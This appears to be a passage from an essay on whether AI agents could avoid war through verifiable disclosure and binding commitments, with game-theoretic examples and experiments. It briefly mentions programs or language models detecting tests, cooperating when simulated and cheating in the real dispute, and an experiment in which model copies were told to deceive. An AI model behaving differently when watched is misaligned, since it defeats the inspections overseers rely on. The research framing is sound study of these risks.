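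DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, prove that agents with this ability always have an efficient equilibrium available, meaning one in which no other outcome would be better for one side without being worse for the other. The result depends on several conditions:

- **Proof:** Each agent can prove its private information and can't fake the proof.
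- **Conditional commitments:** Each agent can make its actions and its disclosures depend on what the other has committed to do.
- **Shared starting beliefs:** Before learning their own private information, the agents agree on how likely each possibility is.
- **A shared random signal:** The agents can draw lots that neither can rig.
- **Punishment:** An agent that refuses to take part faces a response that leaves it no better off than the deal would have. The punishing side must be able to keep its own secrets while it carries this out.

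Being able to prove private information matters as much as being able to commit. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem rules out efficient trade in some cases because a buyer or seller can misstate what a good is worth to them. In the earlier example, a seller who valued the good at 40 and a buyer who valued it at 60 missed a deal worth 20. If both had committed to split the difference and could prove their values to each other, they would trade at 50.

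Clifton concludes that agents that fail to disclose conditionally must be unable to do so. This seems slightly too strong. The theorem shows only that an efficient equilibrium exists. It also allows equilibria in which agents disclose nothing and fight, so agents with all these abilities could still miscoordinate.

### How agents could inspect each other

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent put a copy of itself in a shared secure box. The copies can read each other's full code but can't act outside the box. They work out what each agent has committed to do and report only what both have agreed to release. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. The agents don't need a mediator, but both have to trust the box.

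Two programs that base their decisions on each other could get stuck in a loop, since A's program has to simulate B's, which has to simulate A's, and so on. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton's program discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise cooperates only if the other program cooperates when simulated. An agent can exploit this by deviating, but if the probability is 1%, it gains at most about 2% of the highest possible payoff.

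The programs also must not be able to detect how deep in a simulation they are. A program that detected it was being simulated could cooperate in the simulation and then cheat in the real dispute. Language models that sometimes identify a scenario as a possible test would be poor candidates for such a scheme.

Another problem is proving that the code an agent shares is the code that controls it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that sharing source code may be impractical and agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge the danger of incompatibility and think developers may need to coordinate deliberately.

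Even a rival that understood an agent's code perfectly might not know who would win a war. The code could show how much the agent minds losses or whether it is spiteful, but the agent's strength also depends on computers, factories and weapons, and it would have to prove facts about these separately.

### What inspection can show about intentions

Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behavior by studying its internal workings. They can identify some internal patterns that correspond to concepts and change the network's behavior by altering those patterns. These methods could help an inspector find evidence of a hostile plan. Showing that no such plan exists is much harder, because the inspector would have to understand everything in the network that could lead to an attack.

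A rival needs this kind of negative proof before it can rely on a promise of peace. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, so independently trained agents may not be able to understand each other's commitments. They wrote in 2023 that neither AI systems nor human institutions were transparent enough for their scheme.

Inspectors could also test a copy thousands of times, which nobody can do with a human leader. But the tests show only how the copy behaves in the situations they cover. Trhlik and colleagues found that the rates at which models trade one outcome for another vary with the task, so a copy that seems peaceful under inspection might bargain differently in a crisis.

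### Obstacles to disclosure

Clifton gives three reasons why AI agents might fail to solve these problems, one of which is pressure to move quickly. An agent might be able to design a more transparent successor, but its rivals could grow stronger while it did the work. In the three-type example, a strong B gains 15 by proving its strength. If the redesign lowered B's chance of winning by more than 15 percentage points, B would do better to fight at once.

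Another problem is that agents might gain destructive power before they can inspect each other. This would be temporary, but a war in the meantime could do permanent damage.

The remaining obstacle is computation, which could limit even very advanced agents. A complex civilization's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that others can learn it only by running simulations that require a lot of computation. Grossman gives a smaller example of the same difficulty. A doctor who is willing to explain truthfully his contribution to the study of ulcers might have to teach his patient four years of medicine before the patient could use the information.

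### Is an AI agent's strength measurable?

Goldstein argues that disagreement about who would win is especially likely in a war between AIs and humanity. He gives seven reasons why the winner would be hard to predict and three why the two sides would disagree about it. Some of these reasons also seem to apply to a war between two AI agents.

| Goldstein's reason | Does it apply between two AI agents? |
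|---|---|
| Test scores don't translate into a chance of victory | Yes |
| The fighting may be digital, with little track record | Yes |
| Humans and AIs have different physical vulnerabilities | Mostly no |
| The two sides have never fought before | Yes, until the first war |
| AI systems are hard to interpret | Yes, unless AIs are better at interpreting each other |
| AI systems behave unpredictably in new situations | Yes, and on both sides |
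| AIs make decisions much faster than humans | Mostly no |
| The two sides analyze evidence differently | Less so if their training is similar |
| People may assume that AIs are docile | No |
| Both sides have a reason to bluff | Yes |

Most of the reasons that carry over concern measurement. Researchers often use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, to measure what an AI system can do. Goldstein points out that a good score on a multiple-choice benchmark can create an illusion of understanding, and he cites several papers that found systematic flaws in benchmark design. Even if a benchmark were sound, researchers couldn't tell from a score of 90% how likely a system is to win a war.

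His remedies include better benchmarks for the abilities that matter in war, more interpretability research, and war games that involve AI systems. These could also help two AI agents agree about the odds, if both trusted the results.

An agent can't disclose information that nobody has, not even its developer. But as Goldstein recognizes, a war that is hard to predict needn't cause disagreement, because both sides may share the same uncertainty. If both think that either could win, they can still find a deal. They may disagree, however, if each relies on the test that makes it look stronger. Bluffing may also work better when nobody has a reliable estimate to check the bluff against.

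A rival that sees only an agent's best results may not learn much more. In one version of Milgrom's model, the buyer has time to consider only some of the salesman's facts, so the salesman reports the most favorable ones. The buyer correctly assumes that the other facts are no better than the worst one he has heard, but he can't tell how much worse they are.

Grossman suggests offering a warranty when quality is too hard to check. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can offer to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers will be suspicious of anything less than a full warranty. An AI agent could similarly agree to pay if it lost a simulated battle. This would help only if both sides thought the simulation was realistic and something could make the loser pay.

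### Imperfect inspection can cause wars

Clifton warns that small improvements in disclosure could make conflict worse, even if perfect disclosure would prevent it.

The original private-information example shows how this can happen. Suppose there is a 40% chance that B has the high cost of war. A makes the safe offer of 35, and there is no war. Now suppose A can inspect B with a test that identifies B's cost correctly 75% of the time. If the test indicates a high cost, the chance that B's cost is high rises to two thirds, so A offers only 15. If B's cost is actually low, B rejects that offer and fights. The overall risk of war therefore rises from zero to 15%.

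With a 90% accurate test, the risk would be 6%, and only a perfect test would bring it back to zero. Inspection is more helpful if A would have risked war without it. If the chance that B has the high cost is 60%, A makes the low offer even without a test, and war happens 40% of the time. The 75% accurate test lowers this to 10%. So whether partial transparency between AI agents makes war less likely depends on how cautious they would have been without it.

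### Different starting beliefs

Two agents could disclose everything to each other and still disagree about who would win, because they started with different priors, the beliefs an agent holds before it sees the evidence. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls the difficulty of choosing a prior the "prior selection problem". There are many reasonable priors, and no rule that every rational agent must use to choose between them. Training could give agents different priors if they met different opponents, or even if their networks started from different random numbers.

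For example, suppose A and B each start out as confident as if they had already won eight out of ten wars against the other. They run ten realistic simulations together, and each wins five. Each now estimates its own chance of winning at 13/20, or 65%. Their estimates add up to 130%, and the bargaining range disappears at 125%, so they go to war even though both have seen the same evidence and updated correctly.

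This violates the strict standard that Fearon borrowed from Harsanyi. Conditional disclosure doesn't solve the problem either, because DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem assumes that the agents start with the same beliefs, called a common prior. The agents could agree to adopt a common prior, but they would have to bargain over which one, as they would over standards of fairness.

If A and B ran 20 simulations together and each won ten, both estimates would fall to 60% and a bargaining range would exist again. AI agents may be better able to gather such evidence than human governments, which can't easily run thousands of trial wars together. But simulations are less useful for beliefs about whether a rival will carry out a threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that differences in these beliefs may persist because the evidence about another agent's strategy fits several explanations.

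## New ways for AI agents to bind themselves

In the four-period example, A and B have no secrets from each other, but A attacks because it can't rely on B's promises. If B could bind its later self, any deal that gave A between 230 and 255 of the 400 would be better for both than war.

AI agents may be able to make credible promises, because others could read the software that determines their decisions. But agents could use the same ability to commit themselves to demands.

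### Programs that read each other

In the four-period example, only B will want to break the deal, so only B has to bind itself. A one-sided promise is not enough when both sides could gain from attacking, as in the first-strike example, where A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B attacks first. Suppose A wins with probability 0.6 if both attack at the same time, and A gets 62.5 and B gets 37.5 if both wait.

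| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 62.5, B 37.5 | A 35, B 40 |
| **A attacks** | A 65, B 10 | A 50, B 25 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack, though each would do better if both waited. If A promised to wait no matter what, B would attack and get 40.

Now suppose each side submits a program that will act for it, and each program can read the other before it acts. Both submit the same one: "If the other program is identical to this one, wait. Otherwise, attack." The programs match, so both wait. If B submitted anything else, A's program would attack, and B would get at most 25 instead of 37.5. Likewise, A would get at most 50 instead of 62.5 if it changed its program. Neither side can gain by switching alone, so the two programs are in equilibrium.

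Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in 2004, although *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that the matching program goes back to work from the 1980s. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) that any equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when players choose programs, so two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium.

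Exact matching is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) observes that two programs that rely on it would fail to cooperate if one were written in C++ and the other in Python. A more robust program waits if it can prove that the other program will wait, and otherwise attacks.

When two of these programs meet, both wait, provided they search long enough for a proof. This isn't obvious, since each seems to need a proof about the other before it can act. The explanation is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a system can show that a proof of some claim would make the claim true, then it can prove the claim. Here the claim is that both programs wait. If a short proof of it existed, each program would find the proof and wait, which would make the claim true. So the proof does exist, and both programs find it. Neither can be tricked, as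 long as the system proves only true statements.

Programs could also simulate each other, but this gets harder with more players. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), if each of three programs simulates the other two, every simulation starts almost two more on average, so the process may never end.

All this has worked better in theory than in competition. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs of any kind received each other's code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

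### The commitment folk theorem

In 2010, Adam Kalai and three colleagues proved the theorem about conditional commitments on which Clifton's taxonomy of conflict relies. With such commitments, any outcome that the players can bring about, and that gives each of them at least what it could guarantee alone, can be an equilibrium. The theorem has several conditions:

- **No secrets:** The players know each other's payoffs.
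- **Conditional commitments:** Each player can make its commitment depend on the other's, which means that each has to be able to see what the other has committed to.
- **Joint lotteries:** The players can draw lots together, in case the outcome they want is a mixture of several others.

In the first-strike example, A can guarantee itself 50 by attacking, and B can guarantee itself 25. So if they can divide the stake however they like, any split that gives A between 50 and 75 can be an equilibrium. A binds itself to accept the split if B does the same, and to attack otherwise.

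That interval is the original bargaining range. Conditional commitments remove the temptation to strike first, but they don't determine where in the range the two sides should settle. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that to agree on a particular outcome, the two sides may first have to agree on what would have happened without a deal, and they may disagree about that too.

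### Treaties that AIs enforce

People within a country can rely on contracts because the government punishes those who break them. Rivals have occasionally created a shared enforcer, as the American states did when they gave military power to a federal government, but the world as a whole has never had one.

Optimists think AIs could fill the gap. Rival governments could give control of their weapons to an AI that follows a treaty's rules indefinitely, or their AIs could jointly train a successor to carry out the treaty. The humans wouldn't need to understand the details, but they would have to trust the AIs that worked them out.

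The optimists admit that verification is a serious problem, partly because of the limits of inspection discussed earlier. One side could also sabotage the shared successor, and any method of verification must itself be verified. But they argue that the parties need only enough verification to make the treaty better than the alternative.

In the four-period example, we can calculate how sure A must be that B's commitment is genuine. Suppose B knows whether it is genuine and A doesn't. If it is genuine, B will let A have at most 255, say 100 in the first period and 155 over the other three. If it is fake, A gets the 100 and then at most 75 more, for a total of 175. War is worth 230 to A, so A accepts the treaty if it thinks the chance of a fake is below 25/80, or about 31%, where 25 is the total cost of war and 80 is the improvement in B's position. This is a lower standard than most arms control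 requires, which supports the optimists.

Rising stakes make the standard stricter unless the cost of war rises with them. Optimists expect higher stakes to push rivals to negotiate, while critics think that a side unsure of winning later might refuse to wait and fight now. Suppose the stake in every period is ten times larger but war costs the same. B's position then improves by 800, and A has to be about 97% sure that the commitment is genuine. If the cost of war also grew tenfold, 69% would still be enough. So the critics are right if AI makes the stakes grow faster than the cost of war, which is hard to predict. They also point out that one side might gain a decisive advantage before anyone can build the treaty.

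### Incompatible commitments

So far, commitment has only helped, but it can also lead to war. Suppose A and B can each bind themselves to demanding either 70 or 30 out of 100, without knowing what the other has done. If both demand 30, they split the 100 equally, but if both demand 70, they fight a war worth 10 to each.

| | B demands 30 | B demands 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 30** | A 50, B 50 | A 30, B 70 |
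| **A demands 70** | A 70, B 30 | A 10, B 10 |

As in the earlier example with locked-in demands, each side's better choice depends on what it expects from the other. Demanding 70 is better for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to be modest. If both sides think so, both demand 70 and they fight.

The two sides fight because their commitments are binding. Otherwise, either side could have backed down after seeing that their demands clashed, and taken 30 instead of 10. Clifton therefore thinks no amount of credibility or openness solves this problem, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

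Reading each other's programs doesn't necessarily help either. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows this with two AI assistants trying to schedule a meeting. The same can happen when A and B bargain. Suppose A expects B's program to demand 70 unless A's program is certain to demand 70, in which case B's will settle for 30. A's best reply is a program that always demands 70. If B expects the same of A, both submit that program, and each is wrong about the other.

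### Commitment races

If A binds itself to 70 and B finds out in time, B's best response is to accept 30, so each side wants to commit first. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, credits Daniel Kokotajlo with the idea that AI systems could get into a commitment race of this kind. It resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve, but if both drivers do it at once, they crash.

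The table above also describes a race to commit, if we replace "demand 70" with "commit now" and "demand 30" with "wait and find out more". A should commit now if it thinks B is more likely than not to wait. An agent that commits now has to choose its demand before learning much about its rival or about bargaining. More credible commitments don't fix this, because they make committing first more valuable.

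Transparency could make conflict more or less likely. A country that watches its rival closely will probably notice if the rival starts building a doomsday device, so the two are less likely to commit at the same time. But transparency also makes commitments more useful, because a commitment can't influence a rival who doesn't know about it. Clifton leaves open which effect is larger. The answer seems to depend on timing. If one side learns of the other's commitment before it can make its own, transparency prevents the two from making incompatible commitments but gives an advantage to whichever side commits first.

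### How better commitments can cause more wars

Clifton also warns that agents might do more damage if their commitments became somewhat more credible, because they would threaten more boldly. Take the crisis game from the discussion of backward induction as an illustration. A has 60 and B has 40, and A can demand 70 and threaten war. If B resists and A backs down, A ends up with 55 and B keeps 40.

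Suppose A can install a device that commits it to attack, but the device works only half the time. Resisting is worth 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 40 = 32.5 to B, and conceding is worth 30. B would resist, so A makes no threat and there is no war.

Suppose the device works 80% of the time. Resisting is worth only 28 to B, so B concedes. But if there is also a 30% chance that war would cost B 5 instead of 15, A can't be sure that B will concede, because at the lower cost B expects 36 from resisting. The threat is worth about 64 to A on average, compared with 60 if A does nothing, so A makes the threat, and war follows 24% of the time.

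A would have left the determined B alone if it had known B's cost. Improving commitment without improving disclosure could therefore be worse than improving neither.

### Renegotiating after a clash

One remedy is to layer commitments. An agent binds itself to a demand, but adds that if the demand clashes with the other side's, the two will try a second procedure before fighting.

DiGiovanni and colleagues work out when agents would want to do this. Each program has a default demand and a list of deals it would accept instead of a clash. If both programs have lists and their defaults would lead to war, they look for a deal on both lists.

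In the 70–30 game, A can safely list every deal that gives B 30 and gives A at least 30. B would get 30 even if A won the argument completely, so A isn't rewarding B for holding out. B lists every deal that gives A 30 and gives B at least 30. The only deal on both lists is 30 for each, which wastes 40 but is much better than a war worth 10 to each. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent always has a program that is at least this safe and that it likes at least as much as its original one. With these programs, each agent gets at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome.

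The most important assumption is that nobody punishes an agent for being willing to renegotiate. The agents must also be able to read each other's programs exactly. They may still get only this minimum, because they can disagree about how to divide anything above it.

A milder fallback protects agents that were going to clash anyway, but it may also produce more clashes. In the 70–30 game, once both sides expect to get 30 each when their demands clash, demanding 70 is never worse than demanding 30. Two agents that would have split the stake equally might now both demand 70 and get 30 each.

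Agents could also commit to penalties that grow with the size of the disagreement. A commenter on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* imagines two agents that each commit to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. They end up with 47 each, so together they lose only 6 points. But the losses grow quickly with larger demands. If each demands d, each ends up with 200 − 3d, which is 20 when d is 60, and from 67 upward they destroy everything.

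### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements as a way to limit the damage without making high demands more attractive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the rules that leaves every party at least as well off as before, however they would have played under the old rules, so nobody has to predict who would have given way.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on Chicken, in which two players would normally choose to dare or swerve. The players instead commit in advance to actions and payments that depend on what they write on slips of paper, and then each writes "dare" or "swerve".

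| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs with slips |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives are unchanged, and a player who would have dared should write "dare". Whatever the players write, neither is worse off, and a collision does much less harm. This is possible because the second player can also concede, which produces a larger total payoff but which that player would never normally choose.

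The players can't make such an improvement in the 70–30 game using only their own resources. The 70–30, 50–50 and 30–70 outcomes already use up the whole stake, so one player can get more only if the other gets less. The payoff from a clash must then also stay at 10 to keep the incentives unchanged.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution is to sell a contract to an outsider. Suppose A and B agree never to fight, but if both slips say 70, they keep only 10 each and pay the other 80 to the buyer. A buyer who thinks there is a 20% chance that both slips say 70 would pay up to 16 for the contract, so A and B could each be 8 better off whatever the slips say. One risk is that the buyer profits from a deadlock and so has a reason to provoke one.

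Both schemes assume that agents play games with identical structures in the same way, an assumption that *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally. This is reasonable for an ideal agent but doubtful for a language model, whose choices can change with the task. A model might be more likely to write "dare" on a slip than to launch a real attack. If so, the improvement is no longer safe, because the slips could produce a clash that the real game would not have.

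Clifton mentions a related proposal called surrogate goals. B's developer trains its agent to respond to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as it would to a threat against its real interests. A can then make the harmless threat instead, and carrying it out destroys nothing of value. But the agent has to give in to the new threat as readily as to the old one, or A will go back to threatening real damage.

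### Experiments with agents that can commit

The experiments so far suggest that AI agents can learn to use commitments when there is an obvious deal to commit to. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, small trained agents each propose an action, see the others' proposals, and decide whether to commit. If all commit, the environment forces them to do what they proposed. Otherwise, each agent can choose any action.

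In a prisoner's dilemma, these agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. Without a mutual commitment, they learned to defect almost always, as did agents trained independently with no way to commit. They refused to commit to cooperating when the other player proposed to defect. In a repeated game where one agent could gain in a round only if the other lost, they learned to commit to taking turns, which benefited both over time. The method also worked with up to ten players.

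These results are good evidence that commitment can solve a problem like the first-strike example. They provide little evidence about incompatible commitments, because the agents didn't have to choose between one deal that favored A and another that favored B. The agents also had the large advantage of an enforcer that never failed.

Reading another agent's program is harder than reading a proposal, but language models are fairly good at it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

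An accuracy of 88% might be enough to prevent a war. In the first-strike example, if A is more than about 55% sure that B will wait, it prefers waiting to a war in which both attack. But nobody wrote these programs to fool a rival that was reading them, and in a real dispute B would have a strong reason to do so.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other and revise them after seeing the opponent's previous version. Copies told to deceive their opponents didn't do much better than those opponents. The programs relied on reading each other's code most in the first round, then mostly reacted to how the opponent had behaved. When the researchers simulated competition between selfish, cooperative and deceptive agents, purely selfish agents took over in a game about collecting coins. In the prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative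 or deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. So transparency didn't reliably favor cooperation. In an earlier experiment the researchers cite, transparent agents trained by trial and error didn't learn to cooperate at all.

Glass replaced code with strategies written in plain English. One player either shares a sum equally with a recipient or takes all of it, and a language model makes that choice by applying the player's strategy after reading the recipient's. Every strategy except the unconditionally generous one took the whole sum when the recipient's strategy was purely selfish, and the selfish strategy finished last of nine. Strategies that cooperated only with cooperators did best.

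Plain English avoids the problem of programs in different languages, but the model can misread a strategy. The model also has to decide what happens when two players would each share only if the other would, since mutual sharing and mutual taking are both consistent with that rule. Two of the cooperative strategies took from each other, even though each could read the other accurately, because they had different rules about whom to punish. One punished anyone who was generous to the selfish strategy, and the other punished anyone who took from the generous strategy.

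Partial transparency may be enough to get some of the benefits. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a prisoner's dilemma between programs that had only partial information about each other. More information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium, and led to more cooperation when successful programs spread.

### A model without equilibrium

The bargaining theory of war leaves out most of this. Fearon's models take the parties' ability to commit as given and assume that each correctly anticipates the other. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* focuses instead on how the parties choose their commitments.

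The model has two agents, Alice and Bob, and two phases. In the second phase, they tell each other what they demand and what they will do if bargaining fails. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If they lock in incompatible demands, each carries out its policy, which may be to walk away or to fight.

A program chosen in the first phase makes these decisions. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. The second phase starts at time T, when each agent knows which program the other has committed to. T depends on how soon the agents choose their programs and check each other's, not on a deadline set by someone else.

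Before T, an agent can do three kinds of thing:

- **Commit:** It can restrict its future program without choosing one yet. It might adopt a particular decision theory, for example, or delegate to a successor with a surrogate goal.
- **Control information:** It can open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. If Bob commits to a high demand only because he expects Alice to see it and give way, she may prefer not to look until she has made her own commitment. Bob might do the same, and then neither sees the collision coming.
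- **Prepare:** It can think more, or develop better ways to make and verify commitments.

In DiGiovanni's model, agents can commit one after another, a little at a time, and their abilities can change as they go. He doesn't assume that they know what to expect from each other. The model leaves out private information and less credible commitments, but he expects that adding them wouldn't change which remedies look most promising. He may be right about the remedies, but the example of the device that works 80% of the time suggests that doubts about credibility and hidden costs can change how often agents fight.

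New powers of commitment are consistent with the bargaining theory. The theory predicts war in the four-period example because B can't bind itself, so if B can, it predicts peace. A working AI treaty would remove one of the theory's two causes of war in the way Fearon and Powell described. The costs of war would still create a bargaining range, and war would still occur only if something kept the agents from settling within it.

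But the theory would be less useful for finding that reason. Someone who knew the stake, the odds and the costs in the 70–30 game couldn't say whether A and B would fight. They would also need to know what each expected the other to commit to, and which would learn of the other's commitment first. The older theory explains why a better deal exists, but it assumes away the most likely reason that agents with strong powers of commitment would miss it. For those agents, we therefore need something like DiGiovanni's model as well. The older theory already covers the main danger for agents that can't yet make their promises credible.
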